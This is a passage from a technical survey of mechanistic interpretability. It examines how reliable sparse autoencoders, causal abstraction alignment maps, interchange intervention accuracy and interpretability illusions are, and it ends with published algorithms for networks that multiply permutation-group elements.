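The results are less favourable when the amount of training data changes. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference even with the smaller amounts. They counted a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder weights both matched the same reference latent with a similarity above 0.7. This is stricter than the criterion used by Gerasimov and colleagues, who compare only decoder directions. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both kinds of count, since they can differ for the same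 pair of SAEs.

| SAE on Gemma 2 2B | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, shared latents | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| ReLU, shared latents | 28% | 41% | 47% |

Ghosh and colleagues also report a looser measure, the share of latents that have the same closest counterpart whether matched by encoder or decoder weights, however weak the match. For BatchTopK it was already 67% at 5 million tokens. The starting weights may explain this more than the data does. In two of their three example pairs from the ReLU SAEs, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs began from the same random values. Korznikov and colleagues found that latents can stay close to their starting directions well after reconstruction has nearly levelled off, so two runs with the same starting weights could agree on counterparts before either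 had learned much.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on smaller and larger samples of the same data converge on the same features if training finds the best solution and that solution is unique. Either condition can fail. BatchTopK missed nearly all the features in the artificial data even though a perfect dictionary existed, and the features in a shared plane had no unique solution.

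## Causal abstraction with unrestricted maps: every algorithm matches every network

An SAE with random, frozen parts can still score fairly well because training adjusts the rest. In causal abstraction, training adjusts the alignment map, which locates a proposed algorithm's variables in the activations. The map has to be invertible, but the definition doesn't require it to be linear. DAS uses linear maps because many researchers expect networks to store variables along directions. Some networks don't, including the small GRUs that stored sequences by magnitude, so it seems reasonable to allow nonlinear maps too. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if any invertible map is allowed, almost any algorithm fits almost any network.

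### The theorem

The theorem concerns swaps in which the copied values come from real inputs, as in an ordinary interchange intervention. It says that some alignment map gives an IIA of 100% whenever five conditions hold:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that produces it without a tie.
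4. The network has room to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network and the algorithm give the same output on every input.

These conditions are mild for language models. Texts are countable, and Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different texts different activations. They also checked 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network, repeated the check with ten random seeds, and never found two inputs with the same activations.

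### A map for four inputs

Suppose a network computes AND, so it outputs 1 for the input 11 and 0 for 00, 01 and 10. One of its layers has two coordinates and maps the four inputs to four different points. A researcher proposes an odd algorithm that first sets $v$ to 1 if the two bits agree and 0 otherwise, then outputs 1 if $v$ and the first bit are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm gives the right answer on every input, whether or not the network works that way.

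The alignment map gives each of the four points two new coordinates. The first is $v$, and the second is a number that identifies the input.

| Input | Normal output | New coordinates | Coordinates with the other $v$ | Output the algorithm requires after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | (0, 2) | (1, 2) | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | (0, 3) | (1, 3) | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | (1, 4) | (0, 4) | 0 |

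The map can assign these coordinates only if the activations determine the input, which they do because the four points differ (condition 2). Condition 4 ensures that there is one coordinate for $v$ and another for the identifying number.

Now take 10 as the base input and 11 as the source. The swap turns (0, 3) into (1, 3), a pair that no input produces. The map can therefore send (1, 3) back to any unused point in the layer, and it uses one from which the rest of the network outputs 1. Condition 3 guarantees that such a point exists. Since the network is continuous, all points close enough to it give the same output, so the map can send each swapped pair to a different point and stay invertible. Condition 1 ensures that the inputs and swaps never use up all these points.

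If the base and source have the same $v$, the swap changes nothing and the network gives its normal output. That output must already be correct, which is why the theorem needs condition 5.

This construction does not depend on how the network computes AND. If the researcher had proposed an algorithm in which $v$ is the second bit, only the table's entries would change. In the task framework, this means that for every algorithm the hypothesis class now contains an explanation with zero residual risk, so a perfect fit is not evidence for any of them.

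The proof by Sutter and colleagues works layer by layer and uses a different map from this one, which matters for the experiments. In their map, every coordinate encodes the whole input, and this code determines the value of $v$. A swap between two different inputs therefore always produces a new combination, even if both have the same $v$. The map can determine the output for all such swaps, including those where the network would normally get the answer wrong.

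### Scores on trained and random networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tested three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the activations unchanged, so a greedy search chooses which neurons to swap. The linear map is an orthogonal matrix, as in DAS. The nonlinear map is a RevNet, an invertible neural network that can represent more complex maps as its depth and width increase.

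Their first task was hierarchical equality, the one with two pairs of shapes. Four random numbers represented each shape. The network had three layers of 16 units and was right on more than 99% of inputs. They trained each map on 1.28 million swaps and tested it on 10,000 new ones from the same distribution.

With linear maps, the IIA of the natural algorithm dropped sharply in the third layer, in line with the results in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. That drop would lead a researcher to conclude that the two comparisons are easy to locate only in the early layers. With a ten-layer RevNet, however, IIA was close to 100% in every layer. Even on a network with random weights, the most complex map reached over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

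The test inputs were new random numbers, so the map can't have memorised them and probably made the comparisons itself. A random layer preserves much of its input, and the rest of the network only has to turn the states the map chooses into True or False.

One algorithm, which copies the first shape and does everything else in a single step, did not fit even with a RevNet. Its IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. The RevNet fitted more than 99% of the training swaps when there were 1,000 of them, but no more than 55% when there were 1.28 million. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the RevNet was too small for the map that the proof describes. Their distance measurements suggest that a map must be extremely fine-grained to tell individual shapes apart. In the third layer, the closest activations with the same results for both comparisons were about 45 times closer together than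 the closest ones with different results. Every algorithm therefore fits if maps are unlimited, but a RevNet of a given size still cannot fit some algorithms.

The second task was indirect object identification, in which a language model completes sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver was mentioned first or second, then outputs the other person's name. Sutter and colleagues swapped half the coordinates in the middle layer of Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest models had learned the task, but with RevNet maps the IIA was 100% on randomly initialised models of every size.

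They also followed the 410-million-parameter model through training and found that simpler maps could achieve a near-perfect fit as the model learned. An eight-layer RevNet fitted it almost perfectly at every stage, even before training began. RevNets with one or two layers reached 100% IIA only later in training, and linear maps came close to 100% only at the end. The linear maps' IIA rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, which began to improve around step 3,000.

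Sutter and colleagues tested these maps on new sentences, but the names in them had also appeared in the training sentences. When they used separate sets of names for training and testing, even the complex maps failed on the random model. On the trained model, the nonlinear map still reached 100% and the linear map scored fairly high. The perfect scores on random models therefore seem to depend on recognising particular names, much like the lookup in the proof.

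### Choosing between linear and nonlinear maps

A third experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. The expression "(A and B) or (B and C)" always has the same value as "B and (A or C)", but evaluating them as written involves different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to compute "A and B" and "B and C" in its second layer, and another to compute "B" and "A or C" there. They tested both algorithms on both networks. The table gives the approximate IIA in the second layer.

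| Steps the network computes | Map | IIA for "A and B", "B and C" | IIA for "B", "A or C" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A and B", "B and C" | Linear | 1 | 0.75 |
| "B", "A or C" | Linear | 0.65 | 1 |
| Either pair | Nonlinear | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |

The linear maps identified the right algorithm both times, and the nonlinear maps did not distinguish the two algorithms. But the training had forced each network to store its variables in separate neurons, which is ideal for a linear map. The experiment doesn't show that linear maps would identify the right algorithm in a network that stores its variables differently.

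Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps can reject the right algorithm because the network stores its variables nonlinearly, while those who allow any map will accept any algorithm. Between these extremes, IIA tends to rise with the complexity of the map, and there is no agreed rule for how much complexity to allow.

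Researchers had the same argument about probes. Besides Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, they tried plotting accuracy against complexity and counting the bits needed to describe the probe, but none of these became the agreed standard. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps because the linear scores in the Pythia results followed the model's learning, but they admit they can't justify this preference formally. They also note that linear maps sometimes reached a higher IIA than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may partly learn the task itself.

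### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Restricting the map to a single direction doesn't remove the problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use the example of a network that copies a number $x$. It computes three hidden values and then an output:

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The third hidden value carries $x$ to the output. The first also equals $x$, but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output, but is always 0.

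An interchange intervention along a unit vector $v$ replaces the base state's component in that direction with the source state's:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + (v\cdot h_{\text{source}} - v\cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v$$

Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5, so a successful swap should change the output from 1 to 5.

| Direction $v$ | New hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
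| (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last direction has exactly the same effect as the first, although it leaves $h_3$ unchanged. It detects the difference between the inputs through $h_1$ and writes that difference into $h_2$, which the network never uses. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. They used DAS to find a direction in the activations of an MLP layer. According to an earlier analysis, this layer contributes little to the task. It has 3,072 activations but passes only 768 numbers on to the rest of the model, so its output weights ignore at least 2,304 dimensions. They removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions and tested what was left. They did the same for a direction in the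 residual stream. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each swap removed and how often it changed the model's answer.

| Swap | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
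| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the ignored part, but the residual-stream direction kept most of its effect. Makelov and colleagues consider the MLP direction illusory and the residual-stream direction faithful to the model's computation.

### The reply by Wu and colleagues

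Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, apply the same test to the copying network. The direction that Makelov and colleagues accept, (0, 0, 1), also has a part that the output weights map to zero. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore reject the correct direction.

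This counterexample depends on using the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is shorter than the unit vector the swap formula needs. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling it would make the loss even larger, but the rescaled vector gives hidden values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of exactly 5. The illusory direction also gives 5 after its ignored part is removed and the remainder is rescaled. The copying network is too simple for this test to separate good directions from bad ones, because its output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer and removing the ignored part always leaves a vector along that direction. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction between the illusory and faithful directions artificial in this example, since rotating the hidden layer swaps their roles.

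The general argument by Wu and colleagues is stronger. Activations vary with the input in some directions, and later weights map other directions to zero, but there is no reason for the two sets to be perpendicular. A genuine representation spread over many neurons will therefore usually have a part that later weights map to zero, so losing some effect in the test doesn't prove that a direction is illusory.

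Wu and colleagues also regard changing 4.2% of answers as a failure to find any structure, since GPT-2 solves 91.6% of the examples. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components often share a signal, so a component that removes half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

The score of −8% for the whole layer is harder to dismiss. Swapping the whole layer also swaps the direction inside it, yet the large effect disappears. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. The rest of the MLP layer must therefore shift the preference back by roughly 55 percentage points. In the copying network, the sum is exact. A swap along (1, −1, 0)/√2 changes the output by −4, which cancels the +4 from the illusory direction, so swapping the whole hidden state leaves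 only the +4 from $h_3$.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found that swapping a learned direction often has a larger effect than swapping the whole state. In one sentiment task, swapping a DAS direction in the last state before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B changed the answer three times as much as replacing the entire input did. The usual DAS loss keeps falling as the effect grows. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared across 14 models. IIA can fail to detect this excess, because once a swap has changed the answer, a larger effect in the same direction doesn't raise the score.

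But an excess doesn't prove that a direction is illusory. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 also has a larger effect than the whole residual stream, and Makelov and colleagues have other evidence that the model uses it. Tanyel and Ayvaz's results show only that a larger effect is not stronger evidence that the model uses a direction.

### Linear maps that join unrelated variables

The illusory direction in the copying network at least involves only one variable. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that a linear map can also connect variables that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose a model represents the gender of a sentence's subject as $g$, with −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine. A separate direction $s$ controls the verb, which is singular when $s$ is negative and plural when it is positive. All the subjects are singular, so $s$ is always −1.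 A researcher proposes the absurd algorithm that feminine subjects take plural verbs, and uses the linear map

$$z_1 = g, \qquad z_2 = s - 2g$$

For a masculine base sentence, $z_1=-1$ and $z_2=1$. Copying $z_1=1$ from a feminine source changes $g$ to 1 and, since $s=z_2+2g$, changes $s$ to 3. The model then produces a plural verb, as the algorithm predicts, even though only the map links gender to the verb. A swap in the other direction lowers $s$ to −5 and gives a singular verb.

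This effect is harder to produce with rotations. A swap along one unit vector can change $s$ by at most half the difference in $g$, which here would only move $s$ from −1 to 0. Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can connect any such pair of directions if the inputs separate cleanly enough. They need stricter conditions for rotations.

They tested maps that rotate the activations and then apply a general linear map to just two coordinates. On held-out sentences, these maps connected the subject's gender to the verb's number in Pythia-1b. They also found a "carry the one" variable for two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B, which had not been found using rotations alone. Researchers had considered this variable plausible, unlike the gender rule.

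Sutter and colleagues examined these maps by moving the activations to different points in the two-dimensional space and recording the outputs. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences lay in the regions that produce the matching verbs. In the two suspect cases, the inputs separated along one diagonal and the outputs changed along the other. The map for addition had therefore linked a direction that indicates a carry to one that changes the answer by 10. A similar map could use the same carry signal to change the answer by other amounts.

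Deleting the two dimensions lowered Llama's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is not conclusive, because other parts of a model can compensate for a deletion. But together with the pattern of outputs, it is good evidence that the model does not use this variable to add.

### Ways to restrict the map

One proposal is to require the map to work on new kinds of input. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that agreement under interventions is not enough to show that a system carries out a computation, and warns that a learned match may hold only on the inputs used to find it. The experiment with separate sets of names shows that such a test can work, since it distinguished the trained model from the random one. But the new inputs must rule out the shortcut that the map uses. A map that only looks up familiar names fails on new names, but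 a map that could compare shapes itself still worked on new random numbers. The maps that joined gender to verbs also passed on held-out sentences.

Taking the map's complexity into account gives more information than a single IIA. In the Pythia experiments, a one-layer RevNet eventually fitted the trained model as well as an eight-layer one, and someone who tried only the larger map would have missed this. Comparing the full range of maps on trained and random networks also avoids having to choose one cut-off. But the number of layers measures complexity only for RevNets, and finding that a simpler map fits the trained network doesn't prove that the network uses the variable.

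*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) is stricter and allows only linear maps that never lengthen a vector. If neither an invertible map nor its inverse lengthens any vector, the map must be a rotation or a reflection. This rules out the map in the gender example, but a rotation can still find the illusory direction in the copying network.

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) doesn't learn a map. It keeps some of the network's activations and reads the variables directly from them, so a high IIA can't come from training the map. But because it reads individual activations, it may miss a variable that the network spreads over many neurons, which is the problem that led to DAS.

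*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* suggests that different tasks and different kinds of system may need different restrictions on the map. Sutter and colleagues likewise recommend choosing the restriction case by case, and using linear maps when there is independent reason to think that the network stores the variables linearly.

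## An algorithm that is right on only some inputs

Restricting the alignment map prevents it from performing the algorithm's computation, but the proposed algorithm can still be wrong. Most proposed algorithms then score between chance and 100%. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask what an IIA of 70% means, since it could come from an algorithm that is mostly right or one that is completely misleading.

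### What a middling score can mean

Suppose a researcher tests an algorithm on 100 inputs and swaps between every pair. The algorithm describes the network correctly on 80 of them, and every swap that involves any of the other 20 fails. A swap then succeeds only if the base and the source are both among the 80:

$$\text{IIA} = 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$$

An algorithm can come close to this score while explaining almost nothing. Suppose the output is "yes" for half the inputs, and the algorithm's only variable is the output. The researcher swaps the contents of a location that has no effect on the output. The network keeps its original answer, which matches the source's answer half the time, so the IIA is 50%.

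With yes-or-no outputs, some swaps succeed by luck. If half of the swaps that involve a badly described input succeed this way, an algorithm that is right on a share $r$ of inputs has an IIA of $r^2+(1-r^2)/2$. A given IIA then corresponds to a much smaller share of inputs than it would without lucky swaps.

| IIA | Share of inputs explained, if all other swaps fail | Share explained, if half of them succeed by luck |
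|---|---|---|
| 64% | 80% | 53% |
| 70% | 84% | 63% |
| 90% | 95% | 89% |

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) give a real example of a misleading 70%. They asked Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model, whether a price lies between two bounds, and used a version of DAS to test four algorithms it might be using. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time, which sets a rough upper limit on the IIA.

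| What the algorithm stores | IIA with a random map | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | About 0.50 | 0.90 |
| The same, and whether it is below the upper bound | About 0.50 | 0.86 |
| The midpoint between the bounds | About 0.60 | 0.70 |
| The two bounds as one interval | About 0.60 | 0.72 |

Wu and colleagues reject the last two algorithms. The midpoint algorithm's score of 0.70 is only 40% of the way from the random map's score to Alpaca's accuracy. They also searched a model with random weights that could not do the task, and still found an IIA of up to 69%. Swaps in that model pushed it towards "yes" or "no" regardless of the source, and always giving the most common answer would have scored 66%.

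It helps to score swaps that should change the output separately from swaps that should not, because a location that has no effect on the output scores perfectly on the second kind. If the two kinds are equally common, an overall IIA of 64% could mean 64% on both, or 28% on the first and 100% on the second. The two rates don't show whether the failures come from a few inputs or from all of them equally. Finding that out requires looking at individual pairs of inputs.

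### Groups in which every swap succeeds

*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) represents the pairs of inputs as a graph. Each input is a node, and a line links two inputs if the swaps in both directions give the output the algorithm predicts. The algorithm fits perfectly on any group of inputs that are all linked to one another.

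They studied BERT, an early language model, on 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "plants" and "flowers". The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. The proposed algorithm works out which word is more general and reverses the answer if the sentences contain "not". After about 7 million swaps at one location, a greedy search found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 inputs. The largest contains less than 4% of the inputs, but it is too large to be due to chance alone. If a coin toss decided every link between inputs, the expected number of groups with more than 20 members would be below $10^{-8}$.

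An inert location can produce much larger groups than coin tosses can. If two inputs have the same value of the algorithm's variable, swapping that value between them should change nothing, and swaps at an inert location never change anything. All inputs with the same value are therefore linked, so a balanced yes-or-no variable gives a perfect group containing half of the inputs. Geiger and colleagues call such a group vacuous and count only groups that contain both values.

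In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) similarly required each group to contain at least one pair for which the swap should change the output. This is a weak requirement, because one such pair is enough even for a group of thousands. They also compared their results with those from a BERT that had no training on the task, which better indicates how large a group can get without the mechanism.

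### Several algorithms for one network

Pîslar and colleagues think requiring perfect groups is too strict, since one failed swap disqualifies a group. Their method allows some failures and assigns different inputs to different algorithms.

Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three whole numbers, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, each from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. The candidate algorithms store one of the numbers, the sum of two, or the sum of all three before producing the answer. The algorithm that stores the full sum is trivial, because it doesn't explain how the network reaches the answer, and its IIA was perfect in every layer. The algorithms that store one number fitted well up to layer 4. By layer 11, only the trivial algorithm fitted. In the layers between, the others fitted partly, with $X+Y$ and $Z$ fitting best. They suggest that $X+Y$ beats the other two-number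 sums because GPT-2 can use $X$ when it processes $Y$, but not $Z$, which comes later.

To combine the algorithms, the researcher keeps the alignment map already learned for each one and draws a separate graph for each. A line between two inputs has a weight of 1 if both swaps succeed and 0.5 if only one does. For each algorithm, a greedy search starts with the best-connected inputs and adds more as long as the average weight within the group stays above a minimum IIA set by the researcher. The algorithm with the largest group is assigned those inputs, and the search continues with the rest. Any inputs left at the end are assigned to the trivial algorithm. The strength of the explanation is the share of inputs assigned to the other algorithms.

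A lower minimum raises the strength by admitting inputs that the algorithm gets wrong. In the example with 100 inputs, a group can contain the following numbers of inputs if no input is swapped with itself:

| Minimum IIA | 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs in the group | 80 | 82 | 84 | 89 |

In layer 7 of the network that adds numbers, combined algorithms explained more inputs than single ones when the minimum was 0.9 or higher. For example, combining the algorithm that stores $X+Y$ with one that stores $X$ or $Y$ did better than any of them alone, and combining all the algorithms did best. With a minimum of 0.8, combining them did not help.

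The second task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", with 64 possible inputs. In layer 10, with the minimum IIA set to 1, the single algorithms explained at most 50% of the inputs. A combination of an algorithm that stores X and one that stores X after applying any "not" in front of it explained 75%, and another combination explained 88%.

Some improvement is automatic, because a researcher who can choose between two algorithms for each input can always do at least as well as with one. The choice also splits the inputs into groups, and only swaps within a group count toward the score. If the two groups are equal in size, the score leaves out half of all swaps.

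The logic results also look weaker when compared with what inert locations would give. An inert location produces a perfect group with half of the inputs, and a second inert location, for an independent variable, can cover half of the remainder. This gives 50% for one algorithm and 75% for two, the same as the reported figures, so those figures are no evidence that the network uses these variables. The combination that reached 88% did better than two inert locations could with one group each. The locations also seem to have had some effect, since each algorithm alone could explain all inputs at a minimum of 0.8, whereas an inert location would score about 0.75 for these variables. Addition is a harder test, because no value of $X$ or of $X+Y$ occurs in more than 10% of inputs.

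### Using the groups to revise the algorithm

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for what the well-explained inputs have in common and use it to improve the algorithm. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that failed swaps don't simply reflect the network's own mistakes.
2. Propose an algorithm and find a location for its variable.
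3. Link every two inputs whose swaps succeed in both directions, then search for groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. The search starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs in turn and adds one input at a time.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, and use the difference between the groups to revise the algorithm.

They first tried it on a GPT-2 small trained to evaluate "(A and B) or C" for a string of six symbols. A and B are each true when two particular symbols differ, and C is true when two others are the same. The network was right 99.7% of the time. The initial algorithm had only one variable, the output. DAS located it almost perfectly at the end of the prompt and also found an earlier location with an IIA of about 0.78.

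At that earlier location, the inputs split into a group in which "A and B" was always false and a group in which it was always true. When "A and B" is false, the output equals C, so the location appears to store C. A short calculation supports this. If the location stores C, a swap goes wrong only when C is false in the source and the two inputs differ on "A and B". If A, B and C are independent and each true half the time, the probabilities are 1/2 and 3/8, so the IIA should be

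$$1-\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{3}{8}\approx 0.81$$

which is close to the observed 0.78. The revised algorithm therefore explains the failures of the original one.

Li and colleagues then made "A and B" a variable and repeated the procedure. DAS located it almost perfectly in one place and partly in an earlier one. At the earlier place, A was false throughout the main group, so they infer that A and B are separate variables. But this group is uninformative, because "A and B" is false whenever A is false, so no swap within the group should change the output. A separate search provides better evidence, since it located A itself at the earlier place and C at the location from the first round.

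Li and colleagues describe this as recovering the algorithm from scratch. The procedure did start from the output alone, but they described the groups using A, B and C, which they knew from the formula. In a network whose algorithm is unknown, someone would have to think of those terms first. They also conclude that the network does not use the equivalent formula "(A or C) and (B or C)". The nearly perfect location for "A and B" supports this, but they report no search for "A or C".

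In the next experiment, a pretrained model, Gemma 2 2B, read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered questions such as who filled the cup. The proposed algorithm stores the relevant statement's position in the list and then looks up the person named there. Li and colleagues swapped the whole activation vector at the last token, so no learned map could inflate the score. Only 24% of the pairs among 512 prompts were linked. Most questions in the main group were about the first three statements or the last one, and most questions outside it were about the fourth to ninth.

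They then sorted new prompts with a classifier. The IIA within the main group was 90% when the classifier used only the statement's position and 98% when it used SAE latents. This group contains four different positions, so an inert location would score only about 25% if the positions are equally common.

In the last experiment, Li and colleagues looked in Llama 3.1 8B for a representation of the language spoken in a city. They trained a linear map to change the language without changing other facts, such as the country. Its IIA on held-out data was only 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs were linked. The method found one group of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. Li and colleagues conclude that the map separates a few major languages but does not capture language in general.

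An inert location would produce the same groups. Swaps between two English-speaking cities would all succeed because the answer should stay the same, and swaps between languages would all fail. The most common languages would form the largest groups. So the 98% is not evidence that the location stores even English and Spanish.

### A missing variable or a list of exceptions

An earlier study of questions about lists, *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025), found that in the middle of a 20-statement list, the positional algorithm accounted for only about 20% of the model's answers after a swap. The researchers suspected two other mechanisms: the model might look for the item named in the question, such as the cup, or it might store a pointer directly to the answer. They designed pairs of inputs for which each of the three mechanisms predicts a different answer, and found signs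 of all three.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then built an algorithm that adds the three contributions. Position favours a range of neighbouring statements, which is wider in the middle of the list. They fitted the algorithm's 44 adjustable numbers to 70% of 8,000 combinations of positions and tested it on half of the remainder. On a scale where 1 means the algorithm's probabilities match the model's for every answer, the combined algorithm scored 0.95 on average. Position alone scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for treating all answers as equally likely.

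A few numbers predict thousands of cases, and each added mechanism matters where expected, so the additions do more than fit exceptions. For example, a model that reads from left to right can use the named item to find the answer only if the answer comes later in the statement. Removing this mechanism lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.75 when the answer was the last item, but only from 0.95 to 0.94 when it was the first. Several mechanisms can contribute to the same answer, so assigning each input to a single algorithm would have missed part of this account.

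A list of exceptions, by contrast, improves the score only on the inputs used to make it. In the example with 100 inputs, the researcher could set aside the 20 bad ones and report an IIA of 100% on the others. The list says nothing about 100 new inputs, so the IIA there would return to 64%. Now suppose the researcher finds a rule that recognises 15 of every 20 bad inputs and never rejects a good one. The rule accepts 85 of the new inputs, of which 80 are good, and the IIA among them is

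$$(80/85)^2 \approx 0.89$$

A researcher can therefore use held-out inputs to determine whether the boundary between the groups follows a rule. These inputs must be left out of the graph entirely, because if the researcher holds out only some of the swaps, each input still appears in others, which show whether it is an exception. Pîslar and colleagues built their groups from every possible input and did not test whether a rule found on some inputs would predict the grouping of the rest.

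A rule that works on new inputs may still not describe anything the network does. In the experiment with cities, a classifier predicted the group of a new city with 90% accuracy, but this requires only that the city's language be readable from the activations. A variable counts as missing only if the revised algorithm correctly predicts the effects of swaps that the original got wrong, including swaps between groups. "A and B" met this condition in the logic task, since swapping it at its own location had almost exactly the predicted effect. Li and colleagues found no variable that met it for the cities.

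Testing on held-out inputs of the same kind also can't show whether the same boundary applies to other inputs. Wu and colleagues learned a map for "above the lower bound" with one pair of prices and tested it with another, and the IIA stayed at about 0.94. On their checks of this kind, the alignment they had found in the model with random weights fell to 0%. For questions about lists, the boundary probably does move when the text gets longer. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted 10,000 tokens of filler between the statements, the positional signal almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first statement. If short prompts had led to the rule that position explains the answers for the first three statements, that rule would probably fail on such a text.

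## Two published algorithms for networks that multiply group elements

In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that can be carried out in sequence and undone. The six ways to rearrange three objects form a group. Swapping the objects in places 1 and 2, then those in places 2 and 3, moves the first object to the end and the other two one place to the left. This result is also one of the six rearrangements, and is called the product of the two swaps. Doing the same swaps in the opposite order gives a different product, which moves the last object to the front and the other two one place to the right.

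A network for this group would take one of the 36 ordered pairs $(x, y)$ and score each of the six permutations $z$. Its answer is the highest-scoring $z$, and the correct answer is $xy$, meaning $y$ is applied first and then $x$. Two teams studied small networks trained on the same task for $S_5$, the group of permutations of five objects, which has 120 permutations and 14,400 ordered pairs. They used the same architecture but reported different algorithms.

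The networks have one layer of 128 neurons. Each neuron adds a number that depends on $x$ to a number that depends on $y$, replaces a negative sum with zero, and raises or lowers the score of each $z$ in proportion to the result.

### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm based on representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the elements. For three objects, 3×3 matrices with a single 1 in each row and column will do. The algorithm has three steps:

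1. Look up the matrices $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$.
2. Multiply them to get $\rho(xy)$.
3. For each $z$, multiply by the matrix of the inverse of $z$ and add up the diagonal entries of the result, a sum known as the trace.

With the 3×3 matrices, the trace is the number of objects that $xy$ and $z$ send to the same place. It is 3 for the right answer and 0 or 1 for every wrong answer.

The networks use irreducible representations, which do not split into smaller ones. In the main $S_5$ network, Chughtai and colleagues found two. One represents each permutation as a 4×4 matrix, and the other as a single number, the sign, which is +1 for an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. The traces of these two explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores, and the matrix entries explained almost all the variation in its input weights. Deleting the 4×4 product from the hidden layer raised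 the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than the loss of 4.79 from treating all 120 answers as equally likely. However, that product accounted for only 11.3% of the variance of the neurons assigned to it, and Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how those neurons multiply matrices.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) described a process of elimination instead. Suppose $y$ sends the object in place 1 to place $p$, and $x$ sends the object in place $q$ to place 3. Then $xy$ sends the object in place 1 to place 3 exactly when $p=q$. A neuron can compute $p-q$ and replace negative values with zero. If the result is positive, the network can lower the score of every $z$ that sends the object in place 1 to place 3. A second neuron that computes $q-p$ covers the cases where $p<q$. Nine such tests, one for each pair of starting and final places,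 identify the product of two permutations of three objects. Permutations that share a value of $p$ form a coset, as do those that share a value of $q$.

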